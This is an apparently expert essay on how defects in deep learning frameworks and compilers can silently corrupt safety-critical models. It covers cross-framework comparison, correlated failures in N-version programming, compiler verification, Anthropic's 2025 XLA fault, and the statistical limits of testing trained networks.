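Wide use is good evidence about common operations under common settings. Thousands of teams multiply matrices in 32-bit arithmetic or train standard image networks on popular GPUs, and many of them know roughly what accuracy to expect, so a defect that ruined these jobs would soon be found and fixed. The evidence is much weaker for a rare number format, a new compiler option or an unusual combination of operations, even within the same release.

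The chance that people recognise a defect also depends on the kind of damage it does. Suppose a carmaker can document 100,000 different, comparable jobs with no known corruption. If people would recognise half of the cases where a defect stopped a network from learning, the bound for that kind of failure is 3/(0.5 × 100,000), or 0.00006. If they would recognise only one in 10,000 cases where a defect made the network miss a few unusual pedestrians, the bound for those is 0.3. The carmaker can reasonably use the first figure in a safety argument, as long as it does not present that figure as a bound on all corrupted models.

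Engineers can also use the history when choosing how to run a tool. A carmaker without a strong reason to use an experimental compiler setting can choose the most common one and stay a release or two behind the newest version. Other users will then have already triggered many of the conspicuous defects.

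## Does a second framework give an independent check?

Silent corruptions go unreported because nobody notices them, but a carmaker can look for them by running the same network on the same images in two frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and distrusting the result if they disagree. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. Two programs that disagree can't form a majority, but their disagreement is still a warning. Knight and Leveson mention two early uses in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if two programs differed by more than a threshold, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red. A carmaker's task is easier because it can investigate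 a disagreement before the model goes into a car.

Training is harder to compare. Two correct training runs end with different weights if they start from different random numbers, and even with the same start, rounding differences can grow from step to step. A more practical check is to load the same weights and data into both frameworks, then compare the loss, gradients and weights after one step. This covers only the steps that someone repeats in the second framework. In the ByteDance run, the error entered the weights at step 3,081. A check at every thousandth step would have missed it, and at step 4,000 both frameworks would have started from the same corrupted weights and produced matching results.

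### Do separately written programs fail separately?

If two frameworks each corrupted one model in 1,000, and did so independently, both would corrupt the same model only about once in a million models. Knight and Leveson tested this kind of independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

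Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

In the published counts, a program failed on average about 702 times in a million tests, and an average pair failed together about 13 times. If failures were independent, the pair would have failed together about 0.4 times. Comparing the two programs' outputs would therefore have cut the number of undetected failures at least 50-fold, a worthwhile reduction, but an engineer who assumed independence would have claimed a reduction of about 1,900-fold. The reduction could be larger than 50-fold because two programs that fail on the same test may give different wrong answers.

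About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. That fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests, so the same mistake in two programs does not always produce the same failures.

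The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson say their result may not extend to other programs. But it shows that having separate teams write the programs is not enough to justify multiplying their failure probabilities.

### Difficult inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provide a model in which programs fail together even though their authors worked independently. It rests on the difficulty of an input, which Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, define as the likelihood that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in use and *d*(*x*) its difficulty. Then

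P(one program fails) = Σ *P*(*x*) × *d*(*x*)

which is the mean difficulty. Two programs written independently both fail on a given input *x* with probability *d*(*x*)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = Σ *P*(*x*) × *d*(*x*)²

This is the mean of the squared difficulty. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, and therefore

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

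Independence gives only the first term. It is right if every input is equally difficult, and too optimistic otherwise.

Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of zero. Each program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million expected if failures were independent. Nearly all of this joint failure rate comes from the variance in difficulty. If the first program has failed, the input must be a difficult one, so the second fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

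Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs written by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = mean *d*_A × mean *d*_B + covariance of *d*_A and *d*_B

Suppose methods A and B each have trouble with 1% of inputs. If these are never the same inputs, the covariance is negative and the programs never fail together. If half of the difficult inputs are the same, both programs fail on one input in 20,000. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a negative covariance unlikely in practice, but notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case.

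Different deep learning frameworks seem to have trouble with similar inputs, such as infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). Among 148 bugs in three newer frameworks, such values were involved in 17 of 35 in Apple's MLX, 25 of 30 in MindSpore and 51 of 83 in OneFlow. The fuzzer that found these bugs was set up to try such values, so the shares are higher than they would be for bugs met in ordinary use.

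Popov and Strigini (1998) also point out, in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, that both models describe an average over randomly chosen pairs. A carmaker has one particular pair of frameworks, which can differ greatly from that average. In Knight and Leveson's data, one program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of them. Another Californian program failed on 260 tests, but never on the same test as the Virginia program.

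Testing the chosen pair of frameworks would show whether they fail independently only if failure rates are fairly high. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. Testers would also need a third source of correct answers, since the two frameworks might agree on a wrong answer.

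### What do two frameworks share?

Two frameworks can be less independent than the students' programs in the experiment. The students wrote their own code, whereas two frameworks can run some of the same code, and their developers read the same papers and one another's programs.

| Shared part | Example | Error that both could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Maths library | PyTorch and TensorFlow both use Nvidia's cuDNN library for convolutions on its GPUs | Wrong convolution for a rare layer size |
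| Compiler back end | PyTorch, TensorFlow and Google's JAX can all run on TPUs through XLA | Wrong machine code for one operation |
| Front end | Keras can run a model on several frameworks | Average loss that ignores a smaller last batch |
| Reference algorithm | Developers implement an optimizer from the same paper | Missing special case |
| Ported code | Developers translate a function from another framework | Mistake in the original function |
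| File format | Both frameworks load the network from one file | Weight already wrong in the file |
| Tests | Developers copy expected results from another framework | Wrong expected result |

Most of these errors are hypothetical, but the average-loss error is one of the Keras bugs that Tambon and colleagues collected. The error in the compiler row closely resembles the XLA defect that gave some of Anthropic's users bad answers. If Anthropic had checked the operation with a second framework on the same TPUs, both frameworks would probably have used XLA and could have made the same mistake.

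Engineers can eliminate some of what the two frameworks share. For example, they can run PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU and JAX on a CPU, so that the two don't share cuDNN or GPU hardware. They can also define the network separately in each framework instead of loading a converted file. They can do little if the developers of both frameworks learned an algorithm from the same source.

### What have comparisons found?

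CRADLE, one of the earliest tools for comparing frameworks, uses Keras to switch between them. *Generation-based Differential Fuzzing for Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) reports a new trial of CRADLE and three later tools on TensorFlow, Theano, CNTK and MXNet. CRADLE found no bugs with language networks, and all four tools found few errors in how the frameworks implement operations. The paper attributes this to the frameworks being so similar that their implementations tended to match, bugs included. That is plausible, but the trial did not measure it. Theano, CNTK and MXNet are also no longer developed, which leaves fewer candidates for a second framework.

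*Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023) compares individual functions instead of whole networks. Its tool, TensorScope, finds equivalent functions using tables in the code of converters, which are programs that translate a network from one framework's format to another's. TensorScope then determines which inputs each function accepts, generates at least 20,000 tests per function and flags any pair of results that differs by more than a tolerance, usually 0.0001.

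In 72 hours, it found 257 bugs among 1,658 functions in six frameworks. Of these, 177 were crashes. The other 80 were 46 precision errors, 27 differences in handling invalid inputs and seven mistakes about data storage order. Comparisons between frameworks produced 74 of the 80. Comparisons of equivalent functions within one framework produced only six, although they made up about a third of the pairs. This is good evidence that a second framework reveals errors the first cannot reveal by itself, though some of the 74 were faults in the converters.

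A fault in the tf2onnx converter reduced the accuracy of three complete networks by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The accuracy of MobileNet, an image network, fell from 72.3% to 68.8% when the converter translated it from TensorFlow to ONNX, an open format for exchanging networks. The converter had changed the type of number that certain operations used, and neither framework was at fault. A carmaker that converts its network to check it adds another tool that can go wrong, and some of the disagreements it investigates will come from that tool.

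*The Seeds of the FUTURE Sprout from History* (Li, Wu et al., 2024) reports the 148 bugs in MLX, MindSpore and OneFlow. Its fuzzer, FUTURE, uses a language model to translate programs from old PyTorch and TensorFlow bug reports for newer frameworks. It also generates new programs. In one old bug, PyTorch crashed when creating an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) with enormous dimensions. MLX handled two enormous dimensions correctly but crashed when only one was that large.

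Of the 148 bugs, 40 showed up as crashes or hangs and 59 as differences between a CPU and a GPU. The remaining 49 gave the same result on both, and only the comparison with PyTorch or TensorFlow exposed them. A second framework can therefore catch some of the errors that a CPU-GPU comparison misses. A CPU-GPU comparison missed about 96% of the silent bugs TransFuzz found in PyTorch.

### How many faults are common to both?

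TensorScope's counts can't be used to estimate how many faults two frameworks share, because a comparison finds a silent fault only where the results differ. If PyTorch and TensorFlow returned the same wrong number, TensorScope would count the test as passed. Knight and Leveson similarly criticised the experimenters in two earlier studies for assuming that two programs were correct whenever they agreed. Fixing the faults that such comparisons find could even raise the proportion of shared faults among those that remain.

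FUTURE's translated programs come closer to a measurement. Of 1,530 old bug programs, 156 (10.2%) reproduced the original behaviour after translation. This rate is not the probability that two frameworks share a fault, because a reproduced error message may be the correct response in the new framework, and many translations failed because the new framework lacked the function. The rate also depends heavily on the translator. Without special training, the same language model reproduced only 1.4%. The translated programs revealed 45 bugs in the three frameworks, but a bug in the new framework can differ from the one that led to it, as the identity-matrix example shows.

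Researchers could directly measure how often a second framework repeats the first one's errors. They could take silent bugs with known fixes, run an equivalent test in a version of the second framework from when each bug was still present in the first, and compare both results with an independently calculated answer. The 77 torch.compile bugs used to test other fuzzers would be suitable where an equivalent test exists. Even if the second framework were right in all 77 cases, the probability that it repeats an error could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. The sample would also include only bugs that somebody had noticed, perhaps because another framework gave a different answer, so the true probability could be higher.

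### How large a difference counts as disagreement?

Knight and Leveson gave all their students the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision, because an earlier experiment had shown that harmless rounding differences could look like failures. Testers can't impose such a function on PyTorch and TensorFlow, so they have to choose a tolerance.

An example from Deng and colleagues shows how a tolerance can be too narrow. They converted a small network that used 16-bit numbers from TensorFlow to PyTorch, and the converter switched the calculation to 64-bit numbers. Nine of the ten outputs then differed by more than the tolerance of 0.0001 (absolute and relative), with a largest difference of 0.039. Deng and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency beyond reasonable error, but much of it could come from rounding to 16 bits. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.0625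 apart, so correct rounding alone can cause an error of up to 0.031 in that range.

Besides rounding, differences in how the frameworks are set up also cause false alarms. In the trial of CRADLE and the three later tools, up to 58% of the apparent bugs were false alarms. Some arose because the frameworks started from different random weights, stored images in a different order or had different default settings. Even settings with the same name can differ, so a "momentum" of 0.9 in one framework can mean the same as 0.1 in another. The researchers wrote 15 rules to make the inputs equivalent, and their own tool had a false-alarm rate of 3.1%.

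False alarms matter because real corruptions are rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 models, of which 50 are corrupted, and the comparison flags 90% of the corrupted models and 5% of the sound ones. That produces 45 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 12 is real. If each alarm takes a day to investigate, the engineers will spend more than two working years investigating them, and they will be tempted to widen the tolerance.

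A wider tolerance lets more errors through. Let *r* be the probability that the second framework repeats an error closely enough to agree, and *t* the probability that an error it does not repeat is too small to exceed the tolerance. The probability that a corruption escapes the comparison is then

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *t*

With an *r* of 0.04 and a *t* of 0.2, the probability of an escape is about 0.23. Most of the escapes in this example come from the tolerance, so even a second framework with no shared faults would miss one corruption in five. Running the frameworks on different hardware with different libraries should lower *r*, but it also increases rounding differences, and the wider tolerance they require raises *t*.

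A third calculation, in 64-bit arithmetic, can help show which of two 32-bit results is less accurate. If the two differ by 0.001, and one is 0.00001 from the 64-bit result while the other is 0.00099 away, the second deserves investigation even if 0.001 is within the tolerance. The 64-bit calculation doesn't need a complete framework, because a carmaker could write plain, slow code for the few dozen operations in its own network, without a GPU library or an optimising compiler.

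Writing a separate implementation as a check used to be expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun to experiment with many implementations of one specification. However, a language model has probably learned from PyTorch's source code and may reproduce its mistakes. Engineers would do better to give the model the mathematical definition of each operation and check the resulting code against cases worked out by hand.

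## Can output checks catch errors made when a trained model is converted or compiled?

Conversion and compilation are easier to check than training. Nobody knows which weights a correct training run would have produced, but a compiled model should give the same outputs as the original, so engineers can run both and compare. The test images don't need labels, because engineers are only checking whether the two versions agree. A carmaker can therefore use any footage its test cars have recorded. It also doesn't need to know how many defects the compiler contains.

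### The steps of a comparison

Suppose a carmaker has trained its pedestrian network in PyTorch and wants to run it on the car's computer. A thorough comparison has five steps:

1. Engineers fix the weights, settings and PyTorch version, switch the network from training to inference mode, and record its outputs on a set of images without using the compiler.
2. They export the network to a format such as ONNX and run the exported file on the same images. A disagreement at this point suggests a fault in the exporter, like the one that reduced MobileNet's accuracy by 3.5 points.
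3. They compile the exported network and run it again.
4. They compare the raw scores within a tolerance, as well as the final decisions. If a pedestrian's score drops from 0.95 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the decision is the same, but the compiler has probably made a serious mistake.
5. They repeat the comparison on the car's own hardware, with the exact file that will go into the car. A different chip uses different kernels, so agreement on a workstation is weak evidence about the car.

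The tolerance is less arbitrary here than in a comparison of two frameworks, because engineers can derive it from the accuracy the finished model must have.

### Which version is the reference?

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), which covers helicopter software at Airbus, distinguishes three versions of a model. The training framework model is the one that Keras or PyTorch runs after training. The model description specifies the operations and weights independently of any framework, and leaves out training details such as the learning rate. The target model is the implementation on the aircraft's computer.

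Engineers build the target model from the description, but they compare its outputs with those of the training framework model, because that is the version whose accuracy has been tested against true values. The target preserves the semantics if it implements the description and still meets every accuracy limit that the training framework model met. For any input,

error of target ≤ error of framework model + difference between the two

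One test case is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The Keras model has a mean absolute error of 0.053, and the limit is 0.07. If the deployed version's output never differs from the Keras model's by more than 0.017, its mean absolute error can't exceed the limit. The strictest of the eight limits, on R², leaves a margin of 0.008. On 4,288 test samples, the largest difference between the Keras model and the code on an embedded PowerPC chip was 0.0000007, more than 10,000 times smaller than that margin. A version that used bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit number format, differed by 0.02 and failed.

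The 0.008 margin is too generous for the worst case. The published formula uses the framework model's average signed error, 0.017, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. But a faulty target could push each prediction further in the direction it was already wrong, so the worst case requires the mean absolute error, which reduces the margin to about 0.003. The PowerPC version still passes easily. A version in another 16-bit format, which Valot and colleagues accept, would be borderline because its largest difference was 0.003.

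An applicant could instead work out exactly how the framework computes each operation and reproduce that on the aircraft. Valot and colleagues warn that this is very costly and valid for only one version of the framework, which changes regularly. An exact copy would have to match the order of every addition, the approximations used for functions such as exponentials, and the rounding caused by the compiler and hardware.

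A framework-independent description avoids this, but ONNX is not yet precise enough to be a complete one. Its definitions of some operations lack critical details, and it doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. The team had to modify the exported files before the code generators would accept them. None of the generators they considered supported the weight estimator's main operation, so they rebuilt that model by hand in another design tool. Comparing the final target's outputs with the framework model's can catch mistakes made in any of these steps.

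The comparison can't reveal an error that the framework model already contains. If PyTorch computed an operation slightly wrongly throughout training and testing, the weights have adapted to that error and the measured accuracy reflects its effects. A mathematically correct compiler would then produce a model that behaves differently from the tested one.

### What does agreement on a sample prove?

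Valot and colleagues used the test set as their sample "for the sake of simplicity". They doubt that a test set is always sufficient or appropriate for checking an implementation, although EASA's concept paper limits this verification to the test set. They suggest the description should also state a maximum probability of exceeding the margin. If the 4,288 samples were independent, the zero-failure upper bound on that probability would be 0.0007 at 95% confidence, for flights like those in the sample.

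Larger samples are easy to collect because nobody has to label them. A camera that takes 30 images a second records three million in about 28 hours, and agreement on three million independent images would give a bound of one in a million. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so 28 hours of driving provides far fewer than three million independent tests.

The bound also applies only to images drawn in the same way as the sample. If one recorded image in 10,000 shows snow at night, the three million include 300 such images, and the bound for snow at night is only 0.01. If the test cars never drove in snow, the sample gives no bound for snow. Engineers can add more snow images, but they should then calculate a separate bound for each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs on the road.

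### Errors that a sample misses

Ordinary testing can miss many compiler bugs, as Google found with XLA on its TPU chips. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) report in *XLA from the Trenches* that one pass through the compiler's test suite involves well over a million test executions. Their additional checks have still led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, most of them silent, and another 103 fixes are under review.

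Some of these bugs occurred only with particular tensor shapes. In one, the compiler was supposed to add up partial results from several passes. When one dimension had size 1, it saved a few bytes of memory by not recording which outputs it had already started. Later passes could then overwrite earlier partial results, so 3 + 8 would come out as 8. After a compiler update, one customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. Google's daily checks had flagged the fault a few days earlier, but nobody had fixed it yet. Another bug wrote a value to position 5 of an array and also to position 261, so no test on an array of 200 entries could have revealed it.

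Extreme values cause a similar problem. The compiled hyperbolic tangent returned 0 for the complex number 44 + 0i, when the correct answer is almost exactly 1. An intermediate value had become so large that the chip rounded its reciprocal to zero. The error occurred only when the magnitude of the real part was between about 43.67 and 44.36, so tests with values from −10 to 10 would never have triggered it.

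Testers can't use very large random inputs, because many operations then correctly return infinity or NaN. Comparing outputs then causes false alarms, because two NaNs don't count as equal, and can hide a real error, because two infinities do. Cano and colleagues therefore work backwards through the graph to find input ranges that avoid such results. This makes the alarms more credible, but it probably also keeps some tests from reaching the extreme values where compilers go wrong.

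Running each input once may not be enough either, because race conditions and reads of uninitialised memory can make a compiled program give different outputs for the same input. Suppose such a fault affects one image in 1,000, and each affected image gives a wrong output in one run out of 100. A test that runs 30,000 images once each has about a 0.26 probability of showing the error, but a camera that processes 108,000 images an hour would produce it about once an hour.

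Cached graphs can cause errors when a program compiles the model at run time. To save time, torch.compile keeps a compiled graph and reuses it for later calls that meet recorded conditions. If those conditions are incomplete, the first call can be right and a later one wrong, as in the torch.compile bug that returned 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 6, 7. A test has to call the same compiled model repeatedly, with changing shapes and settings, and check every result. A carmaker can avoid much of this risk by fixing the image size and the number of images per call, compiling once, and installing the resulting file in every car.

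Splitting a compiled kernel to look for an error can make the error disappear. In one case, a program rounded numbers to 16 bits, converted them back to 32 bits, and subtracted them from the originals to measure the rounding error. For 0.1, the result should be about 0.000024. The compiled kernel skipped both conversions, so all 131,072 results were zero. When engineers split the kernel to inspect the intermediate values, the program stored those values in 16 bits, which restored the rounding and made the output correct. Google's engineers now step through the intact kernel and read the values directly from the chip.

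To locate a faulty operation in a large graph, Cano and colleagues first compare each fused kernel with an unfused version on the same chip. If the two disagree, they compare the fused kernel with a slower reference program on a CPU. Agreement with either reference counts as a pass. This is sensible for finding bugs quickly, but it would miss an error common to the fused and unfused versions, just as comparing two frameworks misses an error they share, so a safety argument should require agreement with both references.

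### Proving that a compilation is correct

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has sampled. In translation validation, a checker tries to prove for each compilation that the output program is equivalent to the input program, so nobody has to prove that the compiler itself is always correct. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an ordinary compiler in which each optimisation has to come with a certificate. If the checker can't confirm from the certificate that the new code preserves the old code's meaning, the compiler rejects that optimisation and continues with the next. The compiled program may then run slower than it would have with a working optimisation, but it is still correct.

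That compiler handles only a simple language inspired by Fortran. A better-known example is Alive2, which checks optimisations in LLVM, the infrastructure that many compilers use to generate machine code. According to *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), Alive2 can time out on long instruction sequences and complex formulas.

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a deep learning tool that compares the graph of a model on one device with the graph a framework produces to spread the model over many devices. Scalify puts both graphs into one data structure and uses rules about which operations are equivalent to group equivalent results. If the final outputs are in the same group, the graphs are equivalent.

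Suppose a model multiplies the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 4), which gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Two chips can share the work, with one computing 3 and the other 8, but they must then add their results. Under Scalify's rules, partial products followed by this addition are equivalent to the original multiplication. If the addition is missing, the rule doesn't apply and Scalify flags the operation that uses the partial results. The team tested Scalify on 19 old bugs, four of which were of this kind.

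Scalify detected 17 of the 19 bugs; the two it missed arose outside the graph compilation phase. It also found five new bugs in Amazon's frameworks. It checked Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor. The time doesn't depend on tensor size because Scalify analyzes the model's operations rather than the numbers in its tensors.

The proof assumes that the single-device graph, the descriptions of how the input tensors are divided among devices, and the rules are all correct. The team wrote the rules by hand, in about 6,500 lines of code. A failed proof doesn't always mean a bug, because Scalify can't verify every correct graph. The tests covered only inference.

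Zulkifli and colleagues acknowledge that data races and errors before graph compilation can remain after a successful proof. Their claim that such a proof rules out software bugs as the cause of a badly performing model is therefore too strong. Errors can also enter after the graph is complete. In the rounding case at Google, the optimised graph still contained both conversions, and the compiler made the mistake when it turned the graph into instructions for the chip. Of the defects that Cano and colleagues classified, 43% were in this lowest layer of the compiler. A proof about graphs would not cover any of these defects, although the share partly reflects where they searched with their tools.

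*Axon* (2026) describes an optimiser for tensor programs that checks its own transformations with a method first developed for XLA's rewrite rules. Its proofs hold for tensors of any size with a known number of dimensions, so they would cover the rare shapes that a sample misses. But the proofs use ordinary algebraic laws, which computer arithmetic follows only approximately. They could therefore miss errors like the one in XLA's formula for the complex tangent, which was algebraically correct and failed only because of the limited range of the number format.

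*TorchLean* (2026) avoids a separate export step by defining networks inside Lean, a proof assistant, but reports that its compiler has not yet been proved correct for arbitrary programs. None of these tools provides a proof covering every step from a PyTorch model to the machine code in a car, so engineers still need to compare outputs on the target hardware.

### A compiler fault at Anthropic

The XLA fault that affected some of Claude's users in 2025 shows that a company with extensive tests can miss a compiler error. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. On TPUs, this calculation runs across many chips.

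In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when randomness was switched off, and they added a workaround. The problem was later traced to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the XLA compiler could run some operations in 32 bits because that is faster on a TPU. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, for example, both round to 0.4004 in bfloat16 but remain different in 32 bits, so the token ranked most probable could differ between operations. XLA's settings permit this extra precision by default, so it was expected behaviour and not a defect.

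In late August 2025, the engineers deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed, and this exposed a defect in the compiler. To find the most probable tokens faster, Claude used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. At certain batch sizes, the compiled version could drop the most probable token.

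Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and deployed the change to a small group first. These evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. They were also noisy. If a fault lowered the true score on a 1,000-question benchmark from 80% to 79%, the drop would look like chance, because the standard error of the score is about 1.3 points.

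Comparing the model's lists of probable tokens directly with a reference can be much more sensitive. If each of the 1,000 answers has 500 tokens, there are 500,000 lists to compare, and a fault that drops the most probable token once in 10,000 times would produce about 50 errors. These figures are invented, and the comparison would have to use the live service's batch sizes. Comparing the finished text wouldn't work because Claude normally picks tokens at random, so two correct runs can produce different answers.

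Users' reports revealed the fault. Complaints had been increasing during August, but two unrelated faults were also degrading answers, and the reports didn't point to a single cause. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could examine. The engineers first observed the compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. After user reports suggested that Opus 3 had the same problem, they reversed the change there on 12 September. They couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

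The cause was hard to isolate because the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a small program that gave wrong results on a TPU but correct ones on a CPU, and they sent it to the XLA developers.

Anthropic also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which had become much faster than it once was, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. Claude no longer depended on the faulty operation, but work on the compiler fix was still under way when the postmortem appeared.

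## Can tests of the trained model catch errors made in training?

Engineers can check a compiled network against the original, but they have no reference network for checking the original. They can instead test the original on data they did not use to train it. If it fails rarely enough, it may not matter whether PyTorch computed every gradient correctly.

### The case for judging the model alone

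Let *p* be the probability that the finished network fails on an input from real use. After training, the weights are fixed, and *p* depends only on them and on the program that runs them. If the network handles *n* independent inputs without a failure, *p* is at most 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on how the weights were produced, so it is the same whether the training framework was correct or defective.

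Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) argue in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that certifying machine learning in aircraft requires traceable records of only the trained model (its architecture, settings and weights) and the data set used to test it. They consider records of the training data and software good practice but possibly less critical, since many different models could come from the same data. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo plane.

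Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, make a similar argument under DO-178C. They place training before the software process and treat the trained network as a detailed specification given to the programmers. Testing the network on data can then satisfy most of the checks on such a specification. But their argument covers only level D, the least severe level at which a failure still affects safety. Tracing a detailed specification back to higher-level requirements is impossible for learned weights, and level D does not require it.

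EASA and Daedalean are more cautious. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe evaluating the trained model on a test set and then verifying the deployed version separately. They add that the platforms used to develop and run the model bring their own risks, which developers must evaluate and mitigate. Still, judging the model alone fits aviation's usual rule that a tool needs no qualification if someone verifies its output.

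### How many tests would that take?

The argument is valid, but it needs a lot of data. Xwing's example is a network that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft approaches. An illustrative safety analysis sets a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches, and demonstrating that takes 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. The certification set contains 3,488 images from nine flights. Even if all the images were independent and the network got every one right, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.00086 per image. But images from one flight are very similar, and the requirement is per approach. If each flight included one approach, nine successes would give an upper bound of 0.28 per approach.

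Xwing's cargo airline flew more than 400 flights a week, so it could have recorded 30,000 approaches in about 75 weeks. For functions whose failures are hazardous, the same analysis allows only one failure in ten million approaches, and the fleet would need more than 1,400 years to demonstrate that rate.

Durand and colleagues suggest two ways to address this. The first is to surround the network with other safeguards, such as GPS and a monitor that rejects implausible runway positions, so that the network itself needs only a modestly low failure rate. The second is to run simulations in which an algorithm varies the distance to the runway and the angle of approach, and concentrates on the combinations where the network starts to fail. In a run that they stopped early, the algorithm estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, 58 times the limit. They suggest that an applicant could then switch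 the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

The correctness of the training framework matters only when the requirement is stricter than tests of the trained model can demonstrate. The remaining confidence then has to come from how the engineers built the model, and a framework defect can undermine that confidence.

The bound also assumes that nobody used the test data to choose the model. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good networks with a true accuracy of 95%, tests them all on 10,000 images and keeps the one with the highest score. If chance affects each score independently, that score will be about 0.4 percentage points too high on average. A team that retrains after every poor score could similarly accept a damaged network because of a lucky result. Durand and colleagues therefore want a separate certification team to keep the test data away from the developers.

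### Repeated training runs differ

Testing is less useful for finding out whether training went wrong, because correct runs can give very different results. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained each of six image networks 16 times with identical settings. The accuracy of one network, LeNet5, ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, and four of its 16 runs ended below 20%. After they excluded such failures, accuracy still varied by up to 10.8 percentage points between runs of the same network.

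Much of this variation comes from deliberate randomness, such as random starting weights and the random order of the training data. Pham and colleagues removed this randomness by fixing the seeds, the numbers a program uses to generate its random choices. The accuracy of a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, still varied between 77.3% and 80.2%. The remaining causes were in the software. Parallel processes delivered data in varying order, Nvidia's cuDNN library chose its algorithms by timing them again in each run, and GPU threads added numbers in a different order each time.

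Accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. These percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so the test may have contained very few camels. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners in the accompanying survey, only 10.4% expected fixed-seed runs to differ by two points or more.

The software in that study is now obsolete, but the variation from random seeds remains. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, run on fixed software and hardware with deterministic settings. Of the 122 sets of scores tested against a bell curve, 71 did not fit, including 12 of 28 for image classification and 59 of 94 for forecasting. Forecasting models had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image models. Most studies use three to ten runs, which is too few to show such cases. If one run in 100 is unusually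 bad, ten runs have a 90% chance of including none.

Coakley and Gundersen also cite Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount can substantially change the result. Comparing final weights is therefore a poor way to look for defects. The finding also suggests that a single tiny gradient error may do no more harm than a different seed. An error that recurs at every step is more worrying, because it can lower the scores of all the runs.

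Models with the same test score can still behave differently. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) describes models with nearly the same test accuracy but different decision boundaries. If two networks each have 95% accuracy on the same 10,000 images, each misclassifies 500, but these could be the same 500 images or two entirely different sets.

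### The resolution of a test set

If a network's true accuracy is *a*, the standard error of its score on *n* independent images is

√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

For an accuracy of 95% measured on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000) = 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points. A defect that lowers accuracy by 0.3 points is therefore hard to distinguish from chance. Even if the engineers knew that a correct run would have a true accuracy of exactly 95%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the loss only about 40% of the time. An 80% chance of detection would require about 33,000 images.

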